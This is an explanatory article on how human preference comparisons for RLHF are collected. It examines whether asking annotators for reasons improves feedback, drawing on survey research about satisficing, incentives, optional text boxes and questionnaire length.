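# Asking annotators to explain their preferences: feedback quality, effort and satisficing

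## What does a comparison record, and what do richer interfaces add?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. Usually, a paid annotator reads a prompt and two answers that a language model wrote, then picks the better one. This judgment is called a comparison. Developers use thousands of comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for steering a model towards answers that people prefer. They use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The intuition behind it, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

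Some interfaces record only which response the annotator chose. Others also ask why, and a reason is anything the annotator gives in answer, from a ticked box to a paragraph. Asking for reasons may improve the feedback, but it also makes the job longer, and annotators can cope with long jobs by taking shortcuts.

### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a user in Denver, about 1,600 metres above sea level, asks a chatbot whether pasta takes longer to cook there. Answer A says in two sentences that it does, because water boils at about 95 °C at that altitude, and suggests allowing a few extra minutes. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs long. It explains air pressure well and lists cooking times for several shapes of pasta, but one sentence falsely says that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back up to 100 °C, when it would raise it by only a fraction of a degree. An annotator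 reads both answers and clicks A.

The software stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one as a preference pair. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen. Lambert points out that a pair can be useful even when both answers are wrong.

Developers then commonly fit a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The standard recipe borrows a formula from the statistics of paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the two scores:

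P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the formula predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same prediction. Training compares the prediction with the actual click and applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of that click. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator clicks A. It would be 1.31 for a click on B, which would change the scores much more and in the opposite direction. Once the scores fit the data, the assistant generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and uses the pairs to adjust the assistant directly, raising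 the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

On either route, the annotator's whole contribution is which text goes in the "chosen" slot.

### What the click leaves out

The annotator may have found A far better than B or chosen almost at random. They may have caught the salt error, or they may dislike long answers and have given up on B before reaching the salt sentence. The preference pair is the same in every case, and a reward model can fit it equally well by favouring accuracy or brevity. More pairs help only if, in some of them, the more accurate answer is not the shorter one.

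The annotator could easily have chosen B instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent wrong answers. It also notes that human judgments vary with instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design. If an annotator chooses B because it is friendly and thorough, the click does not record that they missed the salt.

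A comparison also doesn't record how sure the annotator was. A predicted probability of 0.73 for A fits a hundred annotators of whom 73 are sure of A and 27 are sure of B, but it equally fits a hundred who all hesitate and lean slightly towards A. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, because the first looks like a disagreement about taste and the second like a close call, but single clicks can't distinguish them.

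### Richer formats, in rough order of effort

Interface designers have tried to recover the missing information in several ways.

| Format | What the annotator does with the pasta answers | What it adds to the click |
|---|---|---|
| Strength scale | Marks A as slightly better, better or much better | The size of the gap |
| Scores per attribute | Rates A and B separately on correctness, length and so on | The qualities on which the answers differ |
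| Checkbox reason | Ticks "B contains a factual error" on a fixed list | The criterion, in the designer's words |
| Excerpt reason | Highlights the salt sentence | The passage responsible |
| Free-text reason | Writes "B is more useful overall but wrong about salt" | The criterion, the passage and how they weighed up |
| Edit | Deletes the salt sentence from B | A third answer, arguably better than both |

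Strength scales are old and take little effort to use. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale running from one answer to the other, with no midpoint and so no ties. But according to Lambert, that project and others then reduced the ratings to A-or-B labels for training, so the reward model was not trained on how strongly annotators preferred an answer.

Ratings of preference strength can be used in training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, tested a version of the Bradley-Terry penalty that counts a "much better" three times as heavily as a "slightly better". Their raw strength judgments were shaky, scoring 0.489 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar judgments on each pair and dropped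 pairs where those three were still far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no overall winner. This filtering is sensible for training a model, but the higher figures describe agreement only among the judgments that were kept.

A strength scale may also partly record how a contractor trains its annotators. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around "slightly better". Translated's annotators handled the multilingual prompts, which may also have been easier, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

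Scoring each attribute takes more work. Before making any comparison, the HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, or ten ratings per pair. (This is why the order of the table is rough, since ticking one box is surely quicker than giving ten ratings.) The scores do not replace the comparison, because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score. Annotators had a lighter task for MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses. They said which answer was better on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and whether their overall preference was clear or slight. The dataset also includes the time each annotation took, which gives a clue to effort without any extra work for the annotator.

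Checkboxes and highlighted excerpts miss different kinds of reasons. A fixed list covers only the criteria its designer thought of, and an annotator with another objection will tick the closest option. Highlighting needs no list, but it works badly for omissions. If B had not mentioned altitude, there would be no passage to mark.

Free text avoids both problems but is slower to produce and harder to process. HelpSteer3 asked annotators to explain every judgment in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words in total. Three to five annotators judged each of its 40,476 pairs, so the project called for more than 120,000 written reasons. Edits demand the most from annotators, who have to know how to fix an answer as well as identify its faults.

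By 2023 researchers were describing this pattern as a tradeoff between the richness and the efficiency of feedback, and they counted it among the limits of RLHF that better engineering could not remove. Language carries far more information per judgment than a click, but it costs more to collect, and converting it into something a reward model can use is a separate problem.

### Three uses of a reason

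Asking for a reason can justify the extra effort in three ways. An annotator who expects to explain a choice may read more carefully before making it. A reviewer can use the reason to check the work, for example by seeing whether the annotator noticed the error about salt. The reason can also be used in training, so that a model learns from "the claim about salt is false" as well as from the preference for A.

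Asking for a reason can make annotators more careful, help reviewers understand a choice, or give a reward model more information, and it can do any one of these without the others. An annotator who knows an explanation is due might study both answers closely, then type only "A is better". The text is useless to a reviewer or a model, but the choice is still better considered. Another might choose A out of impatience with long answers, then look through B for something to write and find the salt error. A model could learn something true about pasta water from that reason, but a reviewer who took it as an account of the choice would be misled. A third might give an honest, checkable explanation that adds nothing to what the model could already infer from the pair. So an experiment in which reasons improve a reward model doesn't show that they made annotators more careful, or vice versa. In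 HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected written reasons to make the data easier to interpret, then tested separately whether a reward model could learn from them.

All three uses depend on how annotators respond when asked for more than a choice. Conscientious annotators do the extra work, but those who are tired or paid per item may satisfice, which means giving an answer that seems acceptable without doing the work an accurate one needs. They might tick the first box, highlight the opening line, or write "A is clearer" every time. The richer record would then contain no more information than a click, while looking much more trustworthy. If annotators also became careless about the comparisons themselves, it would contain less. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the plain responses are always real preferences. The practical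 questions are whether asking for reasons yields better feedback for any of the three uses, and how much annotators can be asked to do before they start satisficing.

### How developers collect preference data in 2026

Paid comparison work continues. In the September 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The two-sentence section on these workers covers pay and working conditions in general terms and doesn't describe the interface, the instructions or the number of workers.

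Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project at the data company Snorkel in which freelance software engineers compared code from two models and chose the one they preferred, following written guidelines. Each task took about an hour, and some submissions went back and forth with Snorkel's reviewers. Since a single preference can require an hour of skilled reading, an extra minute to write down a reason seems small by comparison.

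*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned one cent per comparison. They were told to balance helpfulness against verbosity according to the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). At that rate, a worker would have to make 40,000 comparisons to earn the top hourly fee in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

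Some expert work has moved from judging answers to writing down what a good answer would be. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people there invented user questions, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. The checklist is close to a set of reasons, written before the expert sees any answer to judge.

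Language models also do a large share of the labelling. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on a public collection whose largest component is about 340,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4. HH-RLHF, which human annotators labelled, contributes about 115,000. Models can also supply something like reasons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model noted the kind of task for each pair, how objective the judgment was and which attributes a good answer should have. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 500 and agreed with 87.4% of the objectivity labels. According to Lambert, it is unknown how the leading developers mix human and AI judgments in their latest models.

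Lambert also gives a rare account of how developers buy comparison data. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. Millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model. Lambert calls interface design more art than science, because few people have studied how small changes to the screen affect what annotators do.

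Outsiders can inspect very little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all the human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and he names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release. Bommasani et al. (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, had already found that most developers remained secretive about data labour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks companies what instructions they give the people who produce their data, and how they pay and protect them. The average overall score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a marked fall from the year before. None of the index's 100 indicators specifically covers whether annotators have to explain their choices. Outsiders studying the effects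 of that requirement must rely on a few open datasets and on experiments with other kinds of respondents, mainly survey participants.

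## Why do people settle for good-enough answers?

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did, because they also ask strangers for careful thought and offer little in return. Their main explanation is satisficing, a term borrowed from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon thought people usually search until they find something acceptable and then stop, rather than comparing every option and taking the best, as economists of the time assumed. For example, someone who needs a flat takes the first one that is dry, affordable and near work, without viewing the rest. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

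*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) applied the idea of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, to survey responses. The psychologist Jon Krosnick developed it into a general theory in 1991, and *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviewed the evidence.

### Four steps, and how people skimp on them

A careful answer takes four mental steps, according to *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available responses.

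An annotator comparing the two pasta answers does much the same. They decide whether "better" means more accurate or more useful to someone cooking. A survey respondent can find most of what they need in memory, but the annotator also has to read both answers and know, or look up, how a spoonful of salt affects boiling water. The annotator then weighs B's fuller explanation against its false sentence and expresses the result in a form the interface accepts, such as "A is slightly better".

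When someone does all this thoroughly, Krosnick calls it optimizing. In weak satisficing, the person still takes every step, but carelessly. They might skim B, decide they like its tone, and choose it. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment. They glance at the question and pick whatever looks reasonable, based on a cue in the wording, or choose arbitrarily if they see no cue. An annotator might see four paragraphs next to two sentences and choose the longer response.

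Krosnick places optimizing and strong satisficing at opposite ends of a continuum, so there is no clear point at which honest work turns into cheating. Weak satisficing may be the more awkward kind for developers because the annotator's choices still depend on the text, so they will reject gibberish but miss less obvious errors.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

According to Krosnick, people satisfice more as a task gets harder, and less as their ability and motivation rise. Obscure wording, distractions, a hurried interviewer and the need to find and combine information all make a task harder. Ability depends on general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic and whether someone already has an opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much someone enjoys thinking, whether the topic matters to them, whether they believe the survey will do any good, how tired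 they are and how the interviewer behaves.

Krosnick's 1991 paper combined the three in a formula:

P(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because none of the factors has a natural unit and nothing keeps the ratio below 1. The important point is that the factors multiply, so the same increase in difficulty raises the ratio more for less motivated annotators. If the weights and ability are all 1, doubling difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.20 for an annotator with a motivation of 10, and from 0.25 to 0.50 for one with a motivation of 4.

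Many studies support the separate factors. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that people rounded their answers more often when they were low in ability or motivation and when the question was harder. They rounded less when they consulted their records, which made the task easier. (For an annotator, the equivalent might be a link to a reliable page about boiling points.)

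*Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts et al., 2019) reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015. Difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 74% of the studies that examined it, motivation in 68% and ability in 61%. The claim that these factors multiply each other's effects has weaker support. Of the 64 studies that examined more than one factor, and so could have tested for a combined effect, only half reported one. These counts probably overstate the support for the theory, because they cover published results and journals tend to favour positive findings.

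### The same shortcuts on a comparison screen

Most of the shortcuts described in the survey literature have a plausible counterpart in comparison work. The pairings below are inferences from survey theory, and the last column lists ways the same record could arise without the shortcut.

| Shortcut in a comparison | Nearest survey shortcut | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first answer that seems acceptable | Choosing an early option in a list | The first answer is better |
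| Choosing the longer answer | Choosing whatever looks easy to defend | The extra detail is useful |
| Always choosing the same side | Answering arbitrarily, or giving one answer down a whole list | The interface always puts the stronger model on that side |
| Marking "tie" | Saying "don't know" or picking the midpoint | The answers are equally good |
| Giving both answers a 4 on every attribute | Rating every item the same | The answers are alike |
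| Writing "clearer and more detailed" every time | Giving very short answers to open questions | Clarity did decide each case |

The first shortcut is to pick an early option that seems good enough. People start at the top of a list and tend to look for reasons in favour of each option. Since most options on a questionnaire are reasonable, they soon find one they can accept. Krosnick found that whenever the order of written options made a difference, people chose the early ones more often. On a comparison screen, that would favour the left-hand answer among annotators who read from left to right.

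Length is a good cue for a strong satisficer because they can judge it at a glance. They can also justify choosing the longer answer by calling it "more detailed", which sounds like a reason.

A "tie" button can be offered to keep meaningless choices out of the data, but some annotators may use it to avoid a judgment they could have made. Survey researchers offered a "no opinion" option for the same purpose, and Krosnick reports that it did not make the answers more reliable. People who chose it often gave valid opinions when researchers pressed them.

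When annotators give every attribute the same score, they can distort what a developer learns about how the attributes are related. Krosnick and Alwin analysed a survey in which 468 Americans rated how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, were in a child. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. The correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity was only −0.12 in the full sample, but it reached −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed people with more and more identical ratings. Removing such people tends to sharpen contrasts among those who remain, so the change alone is weak evidence that identical ratings had hidden a real trade-off. Better evidence is that the change brought the results closer to those of studies that made people rank the qualities. Annotators who give a 4 for everything could similarly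 make accuracy and coherence look more closely linked than they are.

Some shortcuts in the table are better evidence of satisficing than others. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 22 studies of option order fit the theory and 6 contradicted it. For identical ratings, 15 studies fit the theory and 12 contradicted it.

### Tired, confused or indifferent

An annotator can give a poor answer without satisficing. A tired annotator, for example, may read every line and still miss an error. Fatigue also often leads to shortcuts, because it lowers motivation, but an annotator on piece rates may take them from the first pair of the day. Recording the time of each judgment helps separate fatigue from satisficing, since fatigue should get worse as the session goes on.

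Misunderstanding is a separate problem from lack of effort. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three can work hard and answer consistently, so repeating a question won't reveal the problem. Clearer instructions or someone to ask might solve it. Krosnick cites an experiment in which survey answers became much more valid when interviewers were allowed to explain what the questions meant.

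Some annotators have no preference to report. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people answer political questions from whatever ideas come to mind at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to AI feedback, and distinguish annotators who have no preference at all, perhaps about a routine greeting, from those who construct one on the spot. A constructed preference still gives some evidence of which considerations the annotator found important, but it may change from one day to the next.

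When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They describe much of this inconsistency as a sign of missing or unstable preferences, but carelessness could also produce it. A developer who discards inconsistent annotators may be removing lazy people, or conscientious people who had no view on the questions they were asked. Closer checking might improve the lazy annotators' work, but it can't give the others a preference. Those annotators need a different question or a "tie" button, even though the button also appeals to satisficers.

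A free-text reason sometimes shows which problem the developer has. If the question was about usefulness and the annotator writes "A is kinder", they probably misread the question. A reason reveals less when the annotator had no preference, because people can usually think of something to write.

### Why a required reason pulls both ways

Requiring a reason makes the task harder, which by itself should increase satisficing, according to Krosnick's theory. But it may also increase motivation, partly by suggesting that somebody will use the answers. Accountability may matter as well. Survey respondents are more prone to agree with statements an interviewer reads out by telephone than face to face, and Krosnick suggests this is because they feel less accountable on the telephone. Annotators may feel more accountable if they expect a reviewer to read their explanations, and psychologists have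 run experiments to test whether accountability improves judgment.

Suppose that requiring an explanation makes a comparison 20% harder. If it also raises motivation by 30%, Krosnick's ratio falls by about 8% (1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92). If annotators soon realise that nobody reads their explanations, their motivation doesn't rise and the ratio increases by 20%, or by more if the extra work puts them off. *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions*, in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how difficult tasks affect respondents' motivation.

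### What a shortcut is worth

Pay is only a small part of survey theory, but people often annotate for income. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the relationship between company and annotator as a case of moral hazard, in which one person can take less care while someone else bears much of the resulting loss. The annotator chooses how carefully to work, and the company can't observe that choice directly.

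A toy model, devised for this reference and using invented numbers, shows how a required reason can change the temptation. Suppose annotators earn a fixed amount per comparison and value their time at $15 an hour, because they can spend any time they save on more comparisons. A shortcut is tempting when

value of the time saved > chance of detection × loss if caught

Saving 100 seconds is worth about $0.42 to an annotator. If the chance of detection is 5%, only a loss above $8.33 will deter them, since 5% of $8.33 is $0.42. If a careful comparison takes 150 seconds, it pays about $0.63, so refusing to pay for a bad one is far too small a penalty. The company would have to put a bonus or future work at risk.

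| What the interface requires | Extra time for a careful annotator | Extra time for a careless one | Time the shortcut saves | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a choice | 0 s | 0 s | 100 s | $8.33 |
| Free-text reason | 30 s | 5 s | 125 s | $10.42 |
| Excerpt reason | 10 s | 60 s | 50 s | $4.17 |

Asking for a free-text reason makes cheating more attractive, because a careless annotator can paste a stock phrase while a careful one has to compose a sentence. If the reason must be an excerpt from the response, the careful annotator already knows which sentence to pick, and the careless one has to hunt for something plausible. Crowdsourcing researchers have a rule of thumb that faking a task should take at least as much effort as doing it properly.

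The advantage of excerpts depends on someone checking them. If the software accepts any highlighted text, a careless annotator can mark the opening line in two seconds. The shortcut then saves 108 seconds, and the loss needed to deter it is $9.00, more than if annotators weren't asked for a reason at all.

Free text looks better if it helps reviewers catch annotators who put in too little effort. The chance of detection only has to rise from 5% to 6.25% to offset the added temptation to do so. If it doubles to 10%, the loss needed to deter them falls to $5.21. So whether anyone reads the reasons may matter more than how long the reasons take to write.

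Companies can also improve their chance of detecting low effort by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled a company that checks a sample of each annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. They concluded that gold questions should look like normal items and have answers the company is very sure of. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than a traditional survey check of whether people follow an instruction. But questions with very certain answers may also be easy, in which case they would catch an annotator who clicks at random more reliably than one who skims.

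Under hourly pay, annotators no longer earn more by finishing a comparison 100 seconds early. They may still want to avoid the mental effort, and can do so by leaving the page open while they look at something else. Time records would then make careless work look careful. The company, rather than the annotator, also pays for the time spent writing reasons, at $0.125 for every 30-second explanation. If it responds by setting a quota of comparisons per hour, annotators regain much of the incentive to rush that they had under piece rates.

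The model treats satisficing as a decision, but it may often not be one. Roberts and colleagues found that very few studies considered whether respondents take shortcuts consciously. An annotator who believes that a quick skim is enough won't respond to a penalty for cheating, though an example of what they missed might help.

### What the theory can't easily show

Researchers rarely observe effort directly. They usually infer satisficing from a suspicious pattern of answers, then look at who produces it. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether someone was satisficing, and that people who rated everything alike might really have valued everything alike. They expected parents to answer questions about children more carefully than other people, but found no sign of it. They suggested that parenthood might be a poor measure of how much the topic mattered to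 people, or that importance might not affect satisficing.

The later literature has the same ambiguity. Roberts and colleagues report that when a study fails to find the predicted pattern, researchers tend to conclude that satisficing did not occur in that study, and seldom conclude that the theory is wrong. They also saw little interest among researchers in trying to falsify the theory.

Task difficulty, ability and motivation are also hard to separate. Comparing two legal memos is difficult for most people but routine for a lawyer, so difficulty depends partly on ability, and someone who finds the work too hard may stop trying. It is even hard to tell whether a study measured motivation. Two of the reviewers judged this independently and agreed 67% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35.

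This makes it hard to use the theory to predict how requiring a reason will affect annotators' comparisons. Unless an experiment measures motivation and difficulty separately, the theory fits either result, because a researcher can attribute better comparisons to added motivation and worse ones to added difficulty.

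## What happens to survey answers when more is asked of respondents?

Survey researchers can give randomly chosen respondents a longer or harder task and compare the answers. Some of these experiments closely resemble annotation interfaces that ask for a choice and then an explanation. Survey researchers use the term "probe" for a request to explain an answer the respondent has just given. Many thought an optional probe could do little harm, since respondents can leave the box empty.

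### The cost of an optional box

Luebker (2021), in *How Much is a Box?*, tested this on Lohnspiegel, a German website where people enter details of their job and see how their salary compares. Just before showing the results, the site also asked 22,306 visitors whether they would advise a young person to enter their occupation. They could pick one of four answers, from "Yes, definitely" to "No, definitely not", or choose to skip straight to the results.

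Luebker randomly divided the visitors into three groups. The first group saw only the question. The second also saw a one-line box on the same page, which invited them to give reasons "in a few keywords" if they liked. The third saw the same box on the page after the question.

| What visitors did | No box | Box on same page | Box on next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 81% | 54% | 80% |
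| Chose to go on without answering | 16.6% | 42.0% | 17.5% |
| Left the site | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Wrote a meaningful reason | – | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Typed gibberish or a refusal | – | 0.6% | 1.1% |

When the box for reasons was on the same page as the question, about a third of the expected answers disappeared, even though visitors could have ignored the box. Luebker calculates that the survey lost roughly 3.7 answers to the main question for each meaningful reason it collected. Moving the box to the next page avoided this loss, because visitors saw it only after they had answered. Only about one extra visitor left the site for every five meaningful reasons collected this way.

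Fewer visitors answered when there was a box on the page, but the distribution of answers didn't visibly change. With or without the box, 28% of those who answered chose "Yes, definitely", and the shares for the other three options differed by little more than a percentage point. However, the question asked for an opinion, which has no right answer, so the similar percentages can't show that people thought equally hard.

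Most of the reasons Luebker collected were short, with a median of 36 characters, and "poorly paid" was a common one. Some included details that a fixed list would probably have missed. Retail workers, for example, complained about disrespectful customers as well as about pay and hours. Only seven people wrote something that clearly contradicted their answer.

People also typed more meaningless text in the box on the next page, where it made up about 15% of entries, compared with 8% on the same page. Luebker suspects that some visitors thought they had to enter something before they could continue. If so, a compulsory box might collect much more meaningless text.

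The same-page box reduced answers to the question more on smartphones than on computers. If 80% of people would answer without a box, Luebker's estimates imply that about 59% would answer with one on a computer, and 48% on a phone. The estimates adjust for age, sex and education, but people chose their own devices, so other differences may remain. Yet phone users were also more likely to leave a meaningful reason, at 9.0% against 5.3% of computer users. Their reasons were about a third shorter but covered as many topics. Luebker suggests that using a phone makes people more likely either to do everything or to skip everything.

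These losses may be unusually large. Lohnspiegel's visitors wanted their salary results, and the question delayed them. Only about 7% gave a meaningful reason, compared with 68% to 84% in an earlier experiment with survey panels that Luebker cites. But some of the reassuring studies were too small to detect harm reliably. In one that Luebker re-examines, 13.0% of people quit a questionnaire with 13 probes and 18.4% quit one with 21. With 120 people in each group, a real difference of that size would have reached statistical significance only about one time in five.

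Hadler (2025), in *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys*, compared identical questions with and without open-ended probes. With probes, more people quit and more went back to change earlier answers, but in most cases the probes did not affect answers to the closed questions. An annotator who changes an answer after trying to write a reason for it may have noticed a mistake, or may have switched to whichever answer is easier to defend, and a log of the change would not show which.

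### Longer questionnaires

Each reason that annotators must give also makes a session longer. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that an online questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The share who began it fell as the stated time rose, from 75% to 65% to 62%, according to Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) in *Surely Shorter is Better?*

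Galesic and Bosnjak also shuffled the blocks of questions, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. When it came late, people answered faster, wrote less in text boxes and gave more uniform ratings. Speed alone could mean that they had got used to the format, but shorter and more uniform answers look more like a drop in effort.

Hanson and colleagues tested much longer questionnaires and found almost no harm. In 2021 they wrote to 4,000 Austrian households and invited half to complete the full European Social Survey, which had 274 questions and was expected to take 50 minutes. The other half got a version with 182 questions, expected to take 35 minutes. Both took about ten minutes longer than planned. The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one, a small but statistically significant difference. The two groups of respondents were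 similar in age, sex, education and the other characteristics the researchers compared.

They then looked for signs of careless answering in questions that both groups had received.

| Measure | Shorter version | Longer version | Change expected if length made people careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions skipped, out of 121 | 3.20 | 3.38 | Up |
| Variation across 21 answers about personal values | 0.42 | 0.43 | Down |
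| Correlation between two opposed statements | −0.58 | −0.64 | Closer to zero |
| Quit partway through (online only) | 13% | 12% | Up |
| Agreed to further contact | 58% | 57% | Down |

None of these differences is statistically clear, and three of the five are in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A small effect is still possible. For example, the data are compatible with about one extra skipped question per person in the longer version. Whether people answered on paper or online mattered far more, with those on paper skipping more than twice as many questions.

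The two results can both be correct, because Galesic and Bosnjak compared early and late questions in the same questionnaire, while Hanson and colleagues compared a long questionnaire with an even longer one. Both results would follow if attention fades during the first 20 minutes and then levels off. The Austrian respondents also had better reasons to persist. They received €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 at the end, and they knew from the invitation how long the survey would take, so people who disliked the length could decline before starting.

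The Austrian result is mildly encouraging for an annotation company, because it suggests that adding 15 minutes to an already long session need not ruin the answers. But it provides little evidence about whether answers were better in the first half hour than in the last, which a company would need to know to set the length of a shift.

### The same answer all the way down

Questionnaires often arrange similar questions in a grid, with a statement in each row and the same scale across the columns. A screen where annotators score several attributes is a small grid too. Grids save space and reading time, but they make it very easy to give every row the same answer by clicking down a single column. Survey researchers call this straightlining, and the identical ratings that Krosnick and Alwin found are an example.

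Position and screen size both seem to affect how uniform answers are. The uniform late answers that Galesic and Bosnjak found were in grids. Luebker cites research in which people on mobile devices straightlined more in large grids than people on computers, even though they took longer to respond. Some of that extra time may have gone on scrolling and tapping, so response time shouldn't be treated as a direct measure of care. Hanson and colleagues presented their 21 values questions one at a time instead of in a grid, which may partly explain why they found no extra uniformity in the longer version.

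Hanson and colleagues used the coefficient of variation to detect straightlining. This is the standard deviation of a person's answers divided by their mean. Someone who gives 4, 4, 4 and 4 scores zero, and someone who gives 5, 2, 4 and 3 scores about 0.37. But the measure also depends on which end of the scale people use, which makes straightlining harder to detect. Alternating between 1 and 2 gives about 0.38, while alternating between 5 and 6 gives only 0.10, although the answers are equally varied.

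Opposed statements are a better check. The researchers asked people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and whether they themselves would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay. Most people who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Straightliners agree with both or disagree with both, which moves the correlation towards zero.

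Hanson and colleagues also checked whether people's answers about trust in eight institutions were consistent with each other, and found similar results for the shorter and longer versions. They had expected less consistency in the longer version. However, straightlining makes such answers *more* consistent, so high consistency doesn't prove that people answered carefully. On an annotation screen, it helps to include attributes on which a good answer shouldn't always score high. For example, a brief, excellent answer should score low for verbosity and high for correctness.

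### Learning which answers bring more work

Surveys use filter questions to avoid asking people about things that don't apply to them. A respondent who says they bought shoes in the last three months has to report what the shoes cost, when they bought them and who they were for, while one who says they didn't skips those questions.

Surveys commonly arrange follow-up questions in two ways. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each "yes", so by the time respondents reach a later question, such as one about shirts, they know that another "yes" will bring more questions. In the grouped format, the survey asks about shoes, shirts and everything else in the section before asking for any details, so respondents don't yet know about the follow-ups and can't answer "no" to avoid them.

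People usually report more purchases when a survey asks all its filter questions first (the grouped format) than when it asks the follow-ups right after each filter question (the interleafed format). In the interleafed format, they may be underreporting to avoid the follow-ups or to avoid sensitive subjects. Earlier experiments on mental health couldn't rule out the second explanation. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011) describes an experiment with mainly ordinary topics, in which the format still made a difference. The difference grew as people met more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder.

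More "yes" answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because some people tend to say "yes" to anything. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested this by comparing answers in a telephone survey with official records. It found strong evidence that respondents in the interleafed format learned to say "no" to save themselves work, and less support for the idea that those in the grouped format were just being agreeable. The 2011 experiment had found no sign that grouping reduced errors, but only some of its questions could be checked. Even with better records, the 2014 study found that people didn't always underreport.

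The size of the effect varies a lot. Eckman (2021), in *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, cites a gap of 11.4 percentage points in a US web survey and a gap of 3.3 points, which was not statistically clear, in a small face-to-face survey in Maryland. Eckman then estimated the gap in the first interview of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which takes about 75 minutes and helps to determine the official US inflation rate. The survey couldn't be altered for an experiment, so Eckman asked 2,198 members of a web panel similar questions in either the grouped or the interleafed format, and used a statistical model to estimate what the survey's respondents would have said in the grouped format. The interleafed questions appeared to miss about five percentage points of purchases.

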